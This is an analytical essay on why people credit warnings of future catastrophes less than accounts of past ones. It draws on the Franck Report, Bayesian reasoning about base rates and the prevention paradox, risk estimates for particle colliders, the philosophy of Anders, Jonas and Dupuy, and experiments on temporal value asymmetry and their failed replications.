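# Why warnings about future catastrophes are harder to credit than accounts of catastrophes that have already happened

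## What it means to credit a warning, and why the comparison is hard

People who write about disasters often claim that nobody listens to a warning until the disaster comes, and that everybody then listens to those who regret their part in it. The atomic bomb is the usual example. In June 1945 seven scientists on the American bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), they changed no decision, whereas writers still quote the regret that Albert Einstein expressed after the war. The general claim is harder to settle than this example suggests, because "listening" can mean several things and a warning differs from an account of a past disaster in much more than its date.

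A warning, as the term is used here, is a statement that some future harm is likely or possible unless somebody acts. Solomon (1995) writes in *Warnings* that a warning has two purposes, to tell people of a future danger and to advise them how to reduce their exposure to it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) has both parts. The scientists predicted that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They recommended showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

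The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in a paper he first gave at Stanford in 2005, points out that someone who announces a catastrophe in order to avert it is describing what would have happened if nobody had taken precautions, which is not a prediction in the strict sense. So a quiet year after a precaution does not refute the warning. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) quotes the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that it would be deeply unjust to mock the people who raised the alarm because the worst never came. Jonas has a point, but a bad forecaster can use the same reasoning to excuse a false alarm.

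A retrospective account reports a harm that has already happened. Testimony of regret is a retrospective account from someone who had a part in the harm, and some of its claims are much better supported than others. It is usually easy to check that the harm occurred, but harder to check that the speaker helped cause it. The claim that things would have gone better if the speaker had chosen differently is about something nobody observed, so it can be as conjectural as any forecast. People who regret something also tend to say what should happen next time, which is itself a warning, and an audience can accept the confession but dismiss the warning.

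### Three senses of credit

Suppose a council writes to tell homeowners that their house is on a flood plain and has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, or about a 26 in 100 chance of at least one flood over a thirty-year mortgage. The owners may credit the letter by believing it, so that they would give the council's figure if asked for the odds. They may be moved by it, so that heavy rain now keeps them awake. Or they may act on it, by buying insurance and moving the boiler upstairs. Any of these can happen without the others. Plenty of people would believe the letter and still sleep soundly, and some would buy insurance only because their mortgage lender insists, without believing the letter.

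Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, divide the response to an emergency warning into six stages: people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it concerns them personally, decide what to do and then do it. They repeat these stages whenever new information arrives. A warning can fail before people decide whether to believe it, because one listener takes a 50% probability to mean the event is nearly certain and another takes it to mean the event is unlikely. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports that people almost always delay between receiving an alert and taking protective action, and that they spend part of this time "milling", or checking with others whether the danger is real.

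Writers in quite different fields make similar distinctions. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why officials notice and accept some warnings of war while others are "ignored, disbelieved or simply not acted upon". PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, treats believing, understanding and acting as separate difficulties in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, and says that people may consider the end of humanity rationally without feeling it.

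Mileti and Peek's sequence has no separate stage for feeling (taking the risk personally comes nearest), but much of the philosophical argument is about feeling. Dupuy holds that even when a catastrophe is on its way "we do not believe what we know". His best illustration is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. In the terms used here, Bergson believed the warnings but was not moved by them. Without this distinction between believing and being moved, Dupuy's phrase sounds like a claim that people think the forecasts are false.

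Action is the easiest of the three to count, but it is easy to misread. Sutton, Kuligowski and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Disaster Warning Messages*, argue against judging a warning by immediate compliance alone, since people may need to weigh their own situation. A tenant on the fourth floor can read the flood letter carefully and rightly do nothing. People can also act for reasons other than trust in the official advice. Mileti and Peek report that during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Counting evacuees would have made the official advice look more persuasive than it was.

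Acting on an account of a past catastrophe differs from acting on a warning, because nobody can prevent a flood that has already happened. People can compensate the victims, punish someone, or build a higher wall against the next one. So when people say "they believed him afterwards", they are often comparing a belief that required nothing of the audience with a precaution that would have required a great deal.

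### What differs besides the date

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, faced the same difficulty when they asked why people seem willing to spend more to save known people than to save an equal number of unknown ones. In 1987 Americans gave over $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler who had spent 58 hours in a well, at a time when money for preventive child health care was hard to raise. Writers had tended to treat this as a single contrast. Jenni and Loewenstein found that it combined several differences, and observed that when the others are removed, the difference between judging before and judging after an event remains. The differences between warnings and accounts of disaster are at least as hard to separate.

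The obvious difference is that the harm in a retrospective account has already happened, whereas the harm in a warning has some probability, often a disputed one. This difference in certainty matters even when the expected loss is the same. Jenni and Loewenstein note from earlier research that most people would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure, so a sure loss weighs more with them than an uncertain one of equal expected size.

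Warnings also tend to be less detailed than accounts of past catastrophes. Experts had warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, but a World Economic Forum article (2021) criticizes them for not specifying how lethal it would be, how easily it would spread or roughly when it would come. The criticism is a little unfair, because nobody can describe a virus that does not exist yet, and a forecaster who gives a date and a death toll anyway makes the warning more vivid but less accurate. Survivors and journalists can report such details without guessing because the events have already happened.

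Past catastrophes also have victims with names, while a warning is about an unknown few among many. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of an air crash. Before the crash, 120 expected deaths in a year are 120 among the millions who fly. Afterward, the victims become their own reference group, the 120 people on board, all of whom died.

People also assign blame more easily after a catastrophe. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, observe that blame is much less clear beforehand, because nobody can foresee and take responsibility for every tragedy that might occur.

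Warnings also differ from accounts of past disasters in how the speaker's motives appear. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist who studies warnings of war, writes that senior officials hear warnings from all sides, usually tied to requests for more spending, and learn to look for the interest behind each one. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, advises experts on how to overcome this suspicion. By contrast, someone who confesses to a part in a disaster usually seems to be speaking against self-interest, though a confession can also repair a reputation.

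The last big difference is whether anything can still be done, and how great a burden it would be. A person who warns is asking others to do something, and that may affect whether they believe the warning as well as whether they act on it. Dupuy cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", by which a community admits that a risk exists only to the extent that it thinks there are solutions. If that is right, a burdensome remedy makes people less willing to believe in the danger.

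In some cases the comparison is also hard because the intended reader may never have seen the warning, and so could not have disbelieved it. The surviving original of the Franck Report, for example, is a secret document, number 2 of six copies, and it is uncertain whether the Secretary of War ever saw it.

A fair test would change only the date of the catastrophe and hold everything else constant. One group of readers might learn that a dam failed last spring and killed forty people, and another that a dam will fail next spring and kill forty, with the same engineer speaking, the same names and photographs, and the same price for the remedy. The researchers would ask separately what the readers believe, what they feel and what they would pay. But an honest engineer can't be as sure about next spring as about last spring, so the researchers must either stipulate a certainty that real warnings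 never have or make both versions doubtful, for example by pairing an unconfirmed report of a past failure with a forecast that has the same odds. Historical comparisons are even less controlled. Einstein was the same man before and after Hiroshima, for example, but afterward his audience had seen what the bomb could do.

### Which warnings people remember

A second difficulty, which matching cannot fix, comes from how people learn about warnings. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, 10 of which concern a harm that will occur if nobody acts. Officials cannot tell which 10. They heed half of all the warnings, more or less at random, and whenever they act on a real danger, they prevent it. They therefore prevent 5 of the 10 real dangers and suffer the other 5. A historian who later starts from the disasters will find an ignored warning behind each one and may well conclude that governments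 never listen, even though these officials heeded half the warnings they received.

The other 95 warnings leave little trace. In 45 cases the officials did nothing and no harm came. These are false alarms in the strict sense, and people forget them. In the other 50 the officials acted and no harm came. Five of those precautions prevented a disaster and 45 prevented nothing, but all 50 look the same from outside. This report uses "prevention paradox" to mean that a successful precaution removes the evidence that anyone needed it. Dupuy likewise writes that prevention, if it works, will appear useless in retrospect.

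False alarms tend to get little attention. The siren meant to warn Carnation, Washington, of a failure at the dam upstream sounded eight false alarms in four years, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Few people outside the valley are likely to have heard of them. If a ninth alarm had been real and residents had ignored it, the town might have become a famous example of an ignored warning.

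Hindsight can also make people see warnings where there were none. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was easier to predict than it really was. The bias makes stray signs of trouble look like clear alerts. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Meyer noticed how often the press claims, after a disaster, that good early warnings had been available, and wondered whether they could really have been so plentiful and so good. For *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto checked the sources that other writers cite as warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the standard case, and found that most did not contain an actual warning. Many contained indications, which someone would still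 have had to turn into a statement about what was coming.

Accounts of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 differ depending on whether they start from the one warning that proved right or from all the warnings managers faced at the time. PauseAI treats it as a case of disbelief, in which the engineer Roger Boisjoly foresaw the explosion and could not get his managers to accept it. In the essay *Hindsight bias*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that, without hindsight, the managers could have prevented it only by attending to every warning sign that seemed as severe as the one about the rubber seals, a policy that costs far more than fixing the seals. Both accounts can be right. Because famous ignored warnings are a selected group, a collection of them cannot settle whether leaders listen well, and Meyer himself allows that the main fault may in the end lie with officials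 who cannot deal with uncomfortable advice.

The same selection affects expressions of regret, which people discuss much less. The confessions people can quote are the ones that found an audience, and nobody keeps a list of the engineers and officials who said they were sorry and were ignored.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish how much more a reasonable listener should trust a report than a forecast, and so how much of the gap needs no psychological explanation, but not what actual listeners do. Experiments can come close to the fair test, and only they can isolate the effect of the date, but their subjects mostly read short invented stories and risk nothing by their answers. Records of what people did around real floods and storms involve real stakes, but they show only actions, from which belief and feeling have to be guessed. They also make it hard to isolate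 the effect of suffering a flood, because a household that has just been through one has also learned about floods.

The history of the atomic scientists is useful for establishing the order of events and people's motives. Letters and minutes can show who read a warning and what reasons they gave for setting it aside, which no survey can recover. But it is a single case, and a famous one, so it may not be typical. Comparing many fields helps with this problem if the comparison includes warnings that officials heeded and false alarms. A list drawn only from disasters would have the same selection bias in a larger sample.

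Polls on AI measure what people believe and, less well, how much they worry. They are a weak guide to what people would give up for a precaution. They also can't show how people would respond to an account of the worst catastrophes after they happened. Researchers can ask about a limited AI accident that has happened, but the gravest warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. After an extinction, nobody would be left to give an account or hear one.

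## Reasons to trust reports of the past more than predictions

A dam that failed last spring has left evidence in many places, such as mud on walls downstream, hospital admission records and a river gauge record that stops partway through. These traces arose separately, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. An engineer who predicts that a dam will fail next spring has no traces of the failure and must infer it from cracks, rainfall records and a theory of how concrete ages. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong. A reasonable listener would therefore believe the report more readily than the forecast, even if the same engineer gave both.

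Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 1% of the dams in some country will fail within ten years unless somebody repairs them. A forecaster warns about 80% of the dams that would fail and 10% of the dams that would stand. Of 10,000 dams, the forecaster warns about 80 of the 100 that would fail and 990 of the 9,900 that would stand. Only 80 of the 1,070 warnings are right, so a listener who hears one should put the chance of failure at about 7.5%, even though the forecaster performs well, catching four failures in five.

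The same calculation is quicker using odds. A warning is eight times more likely for a dam that would fail than for a sound one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of failure by eight, from 1:99 to 8:99. Now suppose the question is whether a particular dam failed last year. The starting probability is again 1%, but the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the dam failed than if it did not. The odds rise to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. Three independent traces, each only ten times more likely after a failure than without one, together give a factor of 1,000, because their factors multiply.

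This arithmetic is the same for past and future events. Three forecasters of the same quality, if they were truly independent, would multiply the odds by 512 and raise the listener's estimate to about 84%. But forecasters are seldom independent. They read the same papers and use the same models, and one who repeats another's conclusion adds no evidence. Some predictions also deserve more trust than much of history. Astronomers can time next year's eclipses to the minute, while historians can only guess how many men died in many medieval battles.

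More research will not always make forecasts as reliable as reports of the past. Dupuy argues in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* that some uncertainty about the future is permanent. An ecosystem can absorb damage for a long time and then collapse at a threshold, so the warning signs come too late to be useful. Nobody can predict an event that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. How people will respond to a forecast is also uncertain. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy notes that predictions of warming by the end of this century ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, and that half of this uncertainty came from not knowing how far people would cut emissions. Records of last century's temperatures don't have this source of uncertainty.

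### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

A listener who puts the danger at 7.5% thinks the warning is probably wrong, but may still have good reason to act on it. On average, a precaution saves money when the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert is greater than its cost. If a dam failure would cost $100 million and a reliable repair costs $5 million, the repair is worth buying at any probability of failure above 5%. An owner who put the probability at 1% before the warning and 7.5% after it should therefore pay for the repair only after the warning, even while thinking that the dam would probably hold without it. If the repair works only half the time, it averts an expected loss of $3.75 million at the higher probability, which is less than it costs, so the owner should not buy it.

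The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss, so it falls as the loss grows. With a city below the dam and $10 billion at stake, the same repair is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 1 in 2,000. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) wants a slogan for the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks educated people forget this, though they remember that correlation is not causation. Price was responding to an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. He argues that the editors could not have known the danger was improbable enough to dismiss.

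Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who aren't having heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go because it fears convicting the innocent. Price asks what level of safety would suit a technology that might kill everyone. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic shuttle failure in 100,000 flights, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted after the Challenger accident put the real figure near 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit for AI. By his own principle, this limit is far too lenient, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, more than any airline would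 accept from a single flight.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) made this kind of calculation about a danger that very probably did not exist. Before a new particle collider started at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Five things had to be true for this to happen, beginning with the existence of stable strange matter, and physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against the first three. Two groups also used observations to set upper limits on the risk, since cosmic rays produce similar collisions in nature and the Moon and stars have survived them.

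One group put the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth during its ten-year life below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and guesses that most people would accept fewer than ten deaths. The physicist who led the panel at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning similar experiments, called the multiplication "absurd". But it exposes a real error by the first group, which had also written that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. At the group's own limit, one destruction of the Earth would be expected in that time.

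These figures are upper limits on the risk. Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. He objected that physicists presented the upper limit as reassuring enough on its own, and one of the groups then withdrew the reassuring language and based its argument on theory. For any such limit, he would ask whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high.

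### When the probability is tiny

Kent derives a much stricter standard from British rules for nuclear waste, which do not allow a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that kills about five people. Consistency with those rules would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be well below one in a million billion, and ten million times lower still if future generations count.

One objection to standards like this is that they would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill ten billion people by magic if he doesn't get it. Anyone who grants him a one in a billion chance of telling the truth faces ten expected deaths, so under the expected-loss rule they should pay. They should also pay the next stranger, who can just as easily make a threat a thousand times larger.

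Price concedes that the point is reasonable. He answers that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which would rule out the stranger, and that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. The second answer defends his example of AI, but not the principle when the claimed probability is tiny. It also relies on figures that, as he acknowledges, other experts in the field dispute.

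Kent's critics objected that he had counted the risks of physics experiments but not their benefits. Kent calls this partly fair. An experiment might, with some small probability, lead to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives, and that should be counted along with the small probability of disaster. This is probably also the best answer to the mugger, since paying him has remote and enormous possible consequences too, and nobody can say whether they would be good or bad. Kent's critics also charged that his standard would halt progress. He replies that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the Brookhaven limits considerably. If a strict policy proved impossible to apply, people could reconsider it then.

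The rule is also only as reliable as the probability used in it. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the wartime bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this number. The scientists' analysis gave physical reasons why the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

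Advocates of an expensive remedy need a better-supported probability than advocates of an inquiry. A poorly supported estimate of a one-in-a-million risk can still justify an inexpensive precaution, such as a year's study by experts with no stake in the experiment, which is much of what Kent asks for, but it is a poor reason to ban a whole field of research. Price's principle is likewise easiest to accept as a modest rule about which dangers deserve proper investigation.

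### Warnings that cannot build a track record

The 80% and 10% in the dam example came from the forecaster's record, so the listener's conclusion depends heavily on whether a record exists and what it shows. If the forecaster had wrongly warned about only 1% of sound dams, a warning would raise the probability of failure to 45%. If the forecaster had wrongly warned about 40% of them, a warning would raise that probability to just 2%.

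The prevention paradox damages even a good forecaster's record. Suppose the owner repairs the dam after a warning and it stands for the next ten years. The repaired dam would have stood whether or not it had needed the repair, so the chance that it needed one stays at 7.5%. An auditor who says the repair was unnecessary will usually be right, even though paying for it was the correct decision.

If every owner heeds every warning, then of the 100 dams that would have failed, the 80 that the forecaster warned about survive and the 20 that the forecaster missed collapse. The record then contains 1,070 warnings, none followed by a failure, and 20 failures that came without warning. This makes a useful forecaster look worse than useless, and a listener who judges by the record will ignore the next warning. Investigators can avoid this mistake by examining the parts that the repair crew removed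 or comparing the repaired dams with similar ones that nobody touched. These methods work less well for a single large event, which is one reason people still argue about whether the Year 2000 computer problem was ever serious.

An unprecedented event has no record, and Price observes that nobody can learn about novel risks by trial and error. A long quiet period is weak evidence of safety when the yearly risk is small. For example, a danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking each year has a 93% chance of not striking in seventy years. If an event would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find that it has never happened, whether the risk was high or low, so people who warn of it will seem to have been wrong until it happens.

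Physicists at Brookhaven partly got around this by looking for similar collisions that occur naturally in places, such as the Moon, whose destruction people could have survived to notice. But Kent points out that they had to make assumptions about how cosmic rays would produce strangelets and how fast the strangelets would move, and neither group put a number on its confidence in those assumptions. Most new technologies have no natural counterpart to check. A listener then has to judge the argument for the danger directly, or judge the person making it by their forecasts on related subjects, and can reasonably end up less confident about the danger than about almost anything in the past.

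### Knowing without believing

Some philosophers think that this account of the sensible listener misses the main problem, because people ignore the gravest warnings even when they have all the evidence they need. Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, blamed the fact that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he says that a person can at best repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that killing a hundred thousand presents no difficulty at all. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he concludes that people's fear is far too small for the danger. They know that a bomb can destroy a city, but a city full of dead people "remains a mere word". He adds a more practical cause. People assume that the bomb is the business of politicians and generals, and leave the worrying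 to them.

Anders's remedy was to stretch the imagination through deliberate exercise, though he admitted that nobody could know in advance whether this would work. Daniel Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, describes Anders's writing as a series of attempts to produce a useful fear. Costello also reports polls from the late 1950s in which most West Germans rejected nuclear arms, and some told interviewers that atomic weapons meant death. So Anders exaggerated when he called his time an age of inability to fear. People were afraid, but their fear faded while the weapons remained, which fits his other observation that people cannot sustain such a fear in ordinary life.

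The gap between what people can make and what they can imagine explains why very large harms leave people unmoved, whenever they occur. Anders says that nobody can mourn a million victims, and this applies whether the victims have already died or might die. The gap by itself therefore does not explain why people would believe accounts of past catastrophes more than warnings of future ones.

The difference between past and future does appear in his retelling of the story of Noah, which e-flux's *The Noah Complex* dates to 1961. Noah has planned a hundred arks but tears up the drawings because nobody believes a flood is coming. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or wife may wear, and walks into the city. As Dupuy quotes the story, a crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah says that many have, and that the dead are the people in front of him. They ask when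 it happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." He is mourning them now because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy may become false, and later a roofer joins them.

Noah has turned a warning into something like a retrospective account, in which the disaster has a date and the victims are people his listeners know. But he has offered no new evidence. Someone who had good reasons to doubt the flood in the morning should have doubted it just as much at night, and a false prophet could have worn the same sackcloth. The trick is defensible if the townspeople already had enough reason to believe him but did not feel the danger, which is how Anders thought people responded to the bomb.

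Hans Jonas, who had studied with Anders at Marburg, saw a different use for fear. Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, explains Jonas's reasoning in his main work, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. People know what they do not want much sooner than what they want, so moral philosophy should consult their fears before their wishes to find out what they value. Jonas also holds that the bad forecast should take priority over the good one, because the survival of humanity comes before every other duty. According to a summary of Jonas's own chapter, also called *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be "a Cassandra in reverse", whose prophecies people would believe and so prevent from coming true.

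The expected-loss rule depends on both the size of a loss and its probability. Fear of this sort may help a person who pictures a world without grandchildren discover how much that loss would matter, but not how likely it is. Giving priority to the bad forecast also gives less guidance than it seems to, because there is usually a bad forecast for a drastic precaution as well.

### Averting a fated catastrophe

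Dupuy draws on both men and makes the boldest claim, that the obstacle to preventing catastrophes is people's disbelief in what they already know. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* he attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against grave harm, because it treats uncertainty as the obstacle instead. As evidence he says that governments used to wait for the catastrophe before acting. He also cites Primo Levi. To explain why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz, Levi quoted an old German saying that what is not morally possible cannot exist.

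These cases are powerful, but they do not show that people who disbelieve a warning usually know it is true and fail to accept it. In the 2005 paper, Dupuy lists three reasons why the present way of life cannot last and calls them all certain. He was right about one of them, global warming. Another was that fossil fuels would soon stop being cheap, but the American shale boom then made oil and gas cheaper for years. A person who doubted that forecast in 2005 was weighing a prediction sensibly.

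Dupuy thinks people disbelieve warnings of catastrophe because they have a mistaken picture of time. They imagine the future as a tree of branches, none of them real until somebody takes it, so a future catastrophe seems unreal to them and cannot frighten them. Dupuy would replace the tree with a loop, which he calls "projected time". People would regard the future as already fixed, look back on the present from it, and act now in response to what they see. Corry Shores, whose *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) reconstructs the theory step by step, notes that Dupuy requires only that this picture be consistent and useful, not that anyone think it true.

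One obvious objection to Dupuy's theory is that nobody can avert a fated catastrophe, so any catastrophe that somebody averts was never fated. Another is that people who really took the catastrophe to be fated might see no point in building an ark. Dupuy accepts both objections and concludes that the catastrophe itself cannot be the fixed point in the loop. He has tried to repair the theory in more than one way.

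In the version Dupuy gave at Stanford, the image of the future should be terrible and credible enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident". The accident has a very small probability, ε, so prevention succeeds with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy insists that prevention succeeds only because ε is greater than zero, since a catastrophe with no place in the future could not deter anyone. But then people are supposed to dread a very small chance of an enormous loss, which Price's principle already gives them reason to take seriously without any new theory of time. Dupuy would object that the accident is part of the one real future, not a branch that people might or might not take, but it is hard to see how this should change what a listener does.

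The other repair, as Shores sets it out, relies on tense. People treat a later moment, rather than the catastrophe, as fixed and say that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then. The statement is true when they make it, but if the moment arrives and nothing has happened, it becomes false from then on. This removes the contradiction, but a listener who understands that the prophecy will become false if enough people act has heard an ordinary warning that the catastrophe will happen unless they do. A listener who doesn't understand this has no reason to act. Anders's carpenter plainly understands, since he comes to make the prophecy false.

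Shores also describes a simpler version, in which the catastrophe is certain but has no date, so people can always postpone it. This makes sense, since everyone knows that they will die and most people still see a doctor. It fits dangers that never entirely go away, and Anders described the bomb as one of them. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he says that even if every weapon were gone, people would still know how to build them, so disarmament could only be a respite. Shores's simpler version does not fit Noah's flood, or any other warning of a single event that a precaution could rule out for good.

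So the charge succeeds against the literal doctrine and leaves only an exercise in which people imagine looking back on the disaster after it has happened. Whether this moves anyone is a question about psychology that can't be settled by a theory of time. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, whose criticisms Shores reports, suspects that people will fear a coming catastrophe enough only if they have already lived through a very severe one, but the exercise is meant to spare them that experience.

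## Experiments that compare past and future events

Psychologists have run experiments that change only whether an event is in the past or the future. Several found that future events moved people more than past ones, though most of the experiments used holidays and office work rather than disasters such as dam failures.

In five experiments reported in *Looking forward, looking back*, Van Boven and Ashworth (2007) asked people how strongly they felt about an event that was either still to come or already over. The events were Thanksgiving Day, menstruation, annoying noises and an imaginary all-expenses-paid ski vacation. According to Florida Tech's *Planning Ahead or Looking Back?*, participants answered questionnaires two weeks before and two weeks after Thanksgiving about how happy the coming Thanksgiving would make them or how happy the last one had made them. People reported more intense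 emotion when looking forward than when looking back, for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

Participants also said they pictured future events more extensively than past ones, and this difference statistically accounted for at least part of the gap in emotion. Another possible explanation is that people expect the next holiday to be more intense than they remember the last one being. Participants showed a slight tendency to do this, but it was only occasionally statistically significant.

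### Larger sums for future events

Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008), in *A Wrinkle in Time*, studied value instead of feeling. They reported a "temporal value asymmetry", a tendency to value a future event more than the same event equally far in the past. In one experiment, participants imagined spending five hours entering data into a computer and said how much they should be paid. According to Fernandes (2018), in *Is the future more valuable than the past?*, people who imagined doing the work in a month asked for $125.04 on average, while those who imagined having done it a month ago asked for $62.20. The two groups did not differ in how difficult they thought the job was, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Explains why the Future is More Important than the Past*.

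Other scenarios gave smaller gaps. Participants choosing wine to thank a friend for a week in a vacation home picked a bottle that was 37% more expensive if the week was still to come than if it was already over. Students whose winter break was about to start said they would pay more to extend it than students who had just finished theirs. This comparison is weak because nobody can extend a break that is already over, so the two groups differed in more than timing.

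In the scenario closest to a catastrophe, a drunk driver had hit a woman. Participants awarded her 42% more in damages when they imagined her suffering as still to come than when they imagined it as over, which is evidence against the idea that people always feel more for victims of past harm. Neither version was a warning, however. In both, the crash had already happened, the driver was clearly to blame, and any pain still to come was certain. The experiment suggests that people can respond strongly to future suffering when they are sure of it, but it did not test how they respond when they are unsure.

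The gap disappeared when participants set the pay for a stranger's work. It also disappeared when each participant judged both a past and a future version of an event. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson inferred from this second result that people themselves consider the gap irrational. Newspaper readers seldom see a flood forecast beside a report of an equally bad flood last year, so a bias they would correct in a direct comparison could still influence how they judge a warning.

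### Repeating the experiments

The results about money have not replicated well. In *Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry in monetary valuation*, El Halabi, Chan and colleagues (2022) closely repeated the data-entry experiment and the comparison between a person's own work and a stranger's. They also repeated an experiment from Caruso's *When the future feels worse than the past* (2010) on whether people judge wrongdoing more harshly before it happens than afterward. All three replications failed, and removing extreme answers made no difference. El Halabi and colleagues did not repeat the accident experiment, so their work does not refute its 42% gap, but that experiment belongs to the same series as results that failed to replicate.

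Caruso himself later failed to find the effect in a study with two philosophers, Latham and Miller. In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, they gave an adapted version of the data-entry task to 1,672 people and kept the 856 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. These participants did not set reliably different pay for past and future work, whether the pay was for themselves, a friend or a stranger. Excluding nearly half the sample weakens the study, but the result agrees with the other replication, and they conclude that the asymmetry may be weak and inconsistent. They also cite a 2019 study by Burns and colleagues, which used a different task and found the reverse asymmetry in adults.

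Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate (2022), in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, asked people to choose between a payment they could receive in the future and one they could have received in the past. People tended to prefer the future payment when the sum was large and the date close, and the past payment when the sum was small and the date distant. In the standard model, a payment of *x* dollars at a distance of *t* days is worth *x*/(1 + *kt*) now, where *k* is the rate at which its value fades. If *k* were higher for the past, people would always prefer the future payment when both payments were equal in size and distance. A higher *k* for the past therefore can't explain the reversal by itself.

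The results about feeling have replicated better. Chin and Feldman repeated parts of the 2007 work in *Revisiting the past-future emotional asymmetry* (2025). They replicated the original result for menstruation, but only partly for Thanksgiving and the ski vacation. The Burns study also found stronger emotion about the future, in adults and in children from the age of six or seven. So people probably feel somewhat more about some future events than about the same events afterward, but the difference depends on the event, and the doubling of pay in the original data-entry experiment is not a reliable guide to its size.

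Researchers have also asked people whether they would rather have a pain in the past or in the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. The patient either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Parfit thought the patient would hope to have had the ten hours. Wheeler (2016), in *Preference for Past Pain*, tested milder versions of this case and found that people would accept additional pain in the past to avoid pain in the future. The preference weakened when they chose for people more distant from themselves.

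Caruso, Latham and Miller asked a similar question with equal amounts of pain. Among participants who considered a painful day of their own without first doing an imagination exercise, 52% preferred it to be over, 24% preferred it to be still ahead and 24% had no preference. When the pain was a stranger's, 38% preferred it to be over and 39% had no preference. The differences between self, friend and stranger were too small to be reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Still, many participants had no preference about when a stranger suffered, and most victims of a catastrophe are strangers to most people who hear about it.

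In the experiments where the date made a difference, people usually reacted more strongly to future events than to past ones, and the failed replications mostly found no difference. These results don't support the idea that people react less strongly to a harm merely because it lies in the future.

### Direction, certainty and control

*The Prioritization of Prospection*, a review by Caruso, Maglio and Van Boven (2024; in print August 2025), is the fullest attempt to explain the pattern. They start from three differences between past and future that hold for every event. Time runs in one direction, so future events approach and past events recede. The past is more certain than the future. People can sometimes change the future but never the past.

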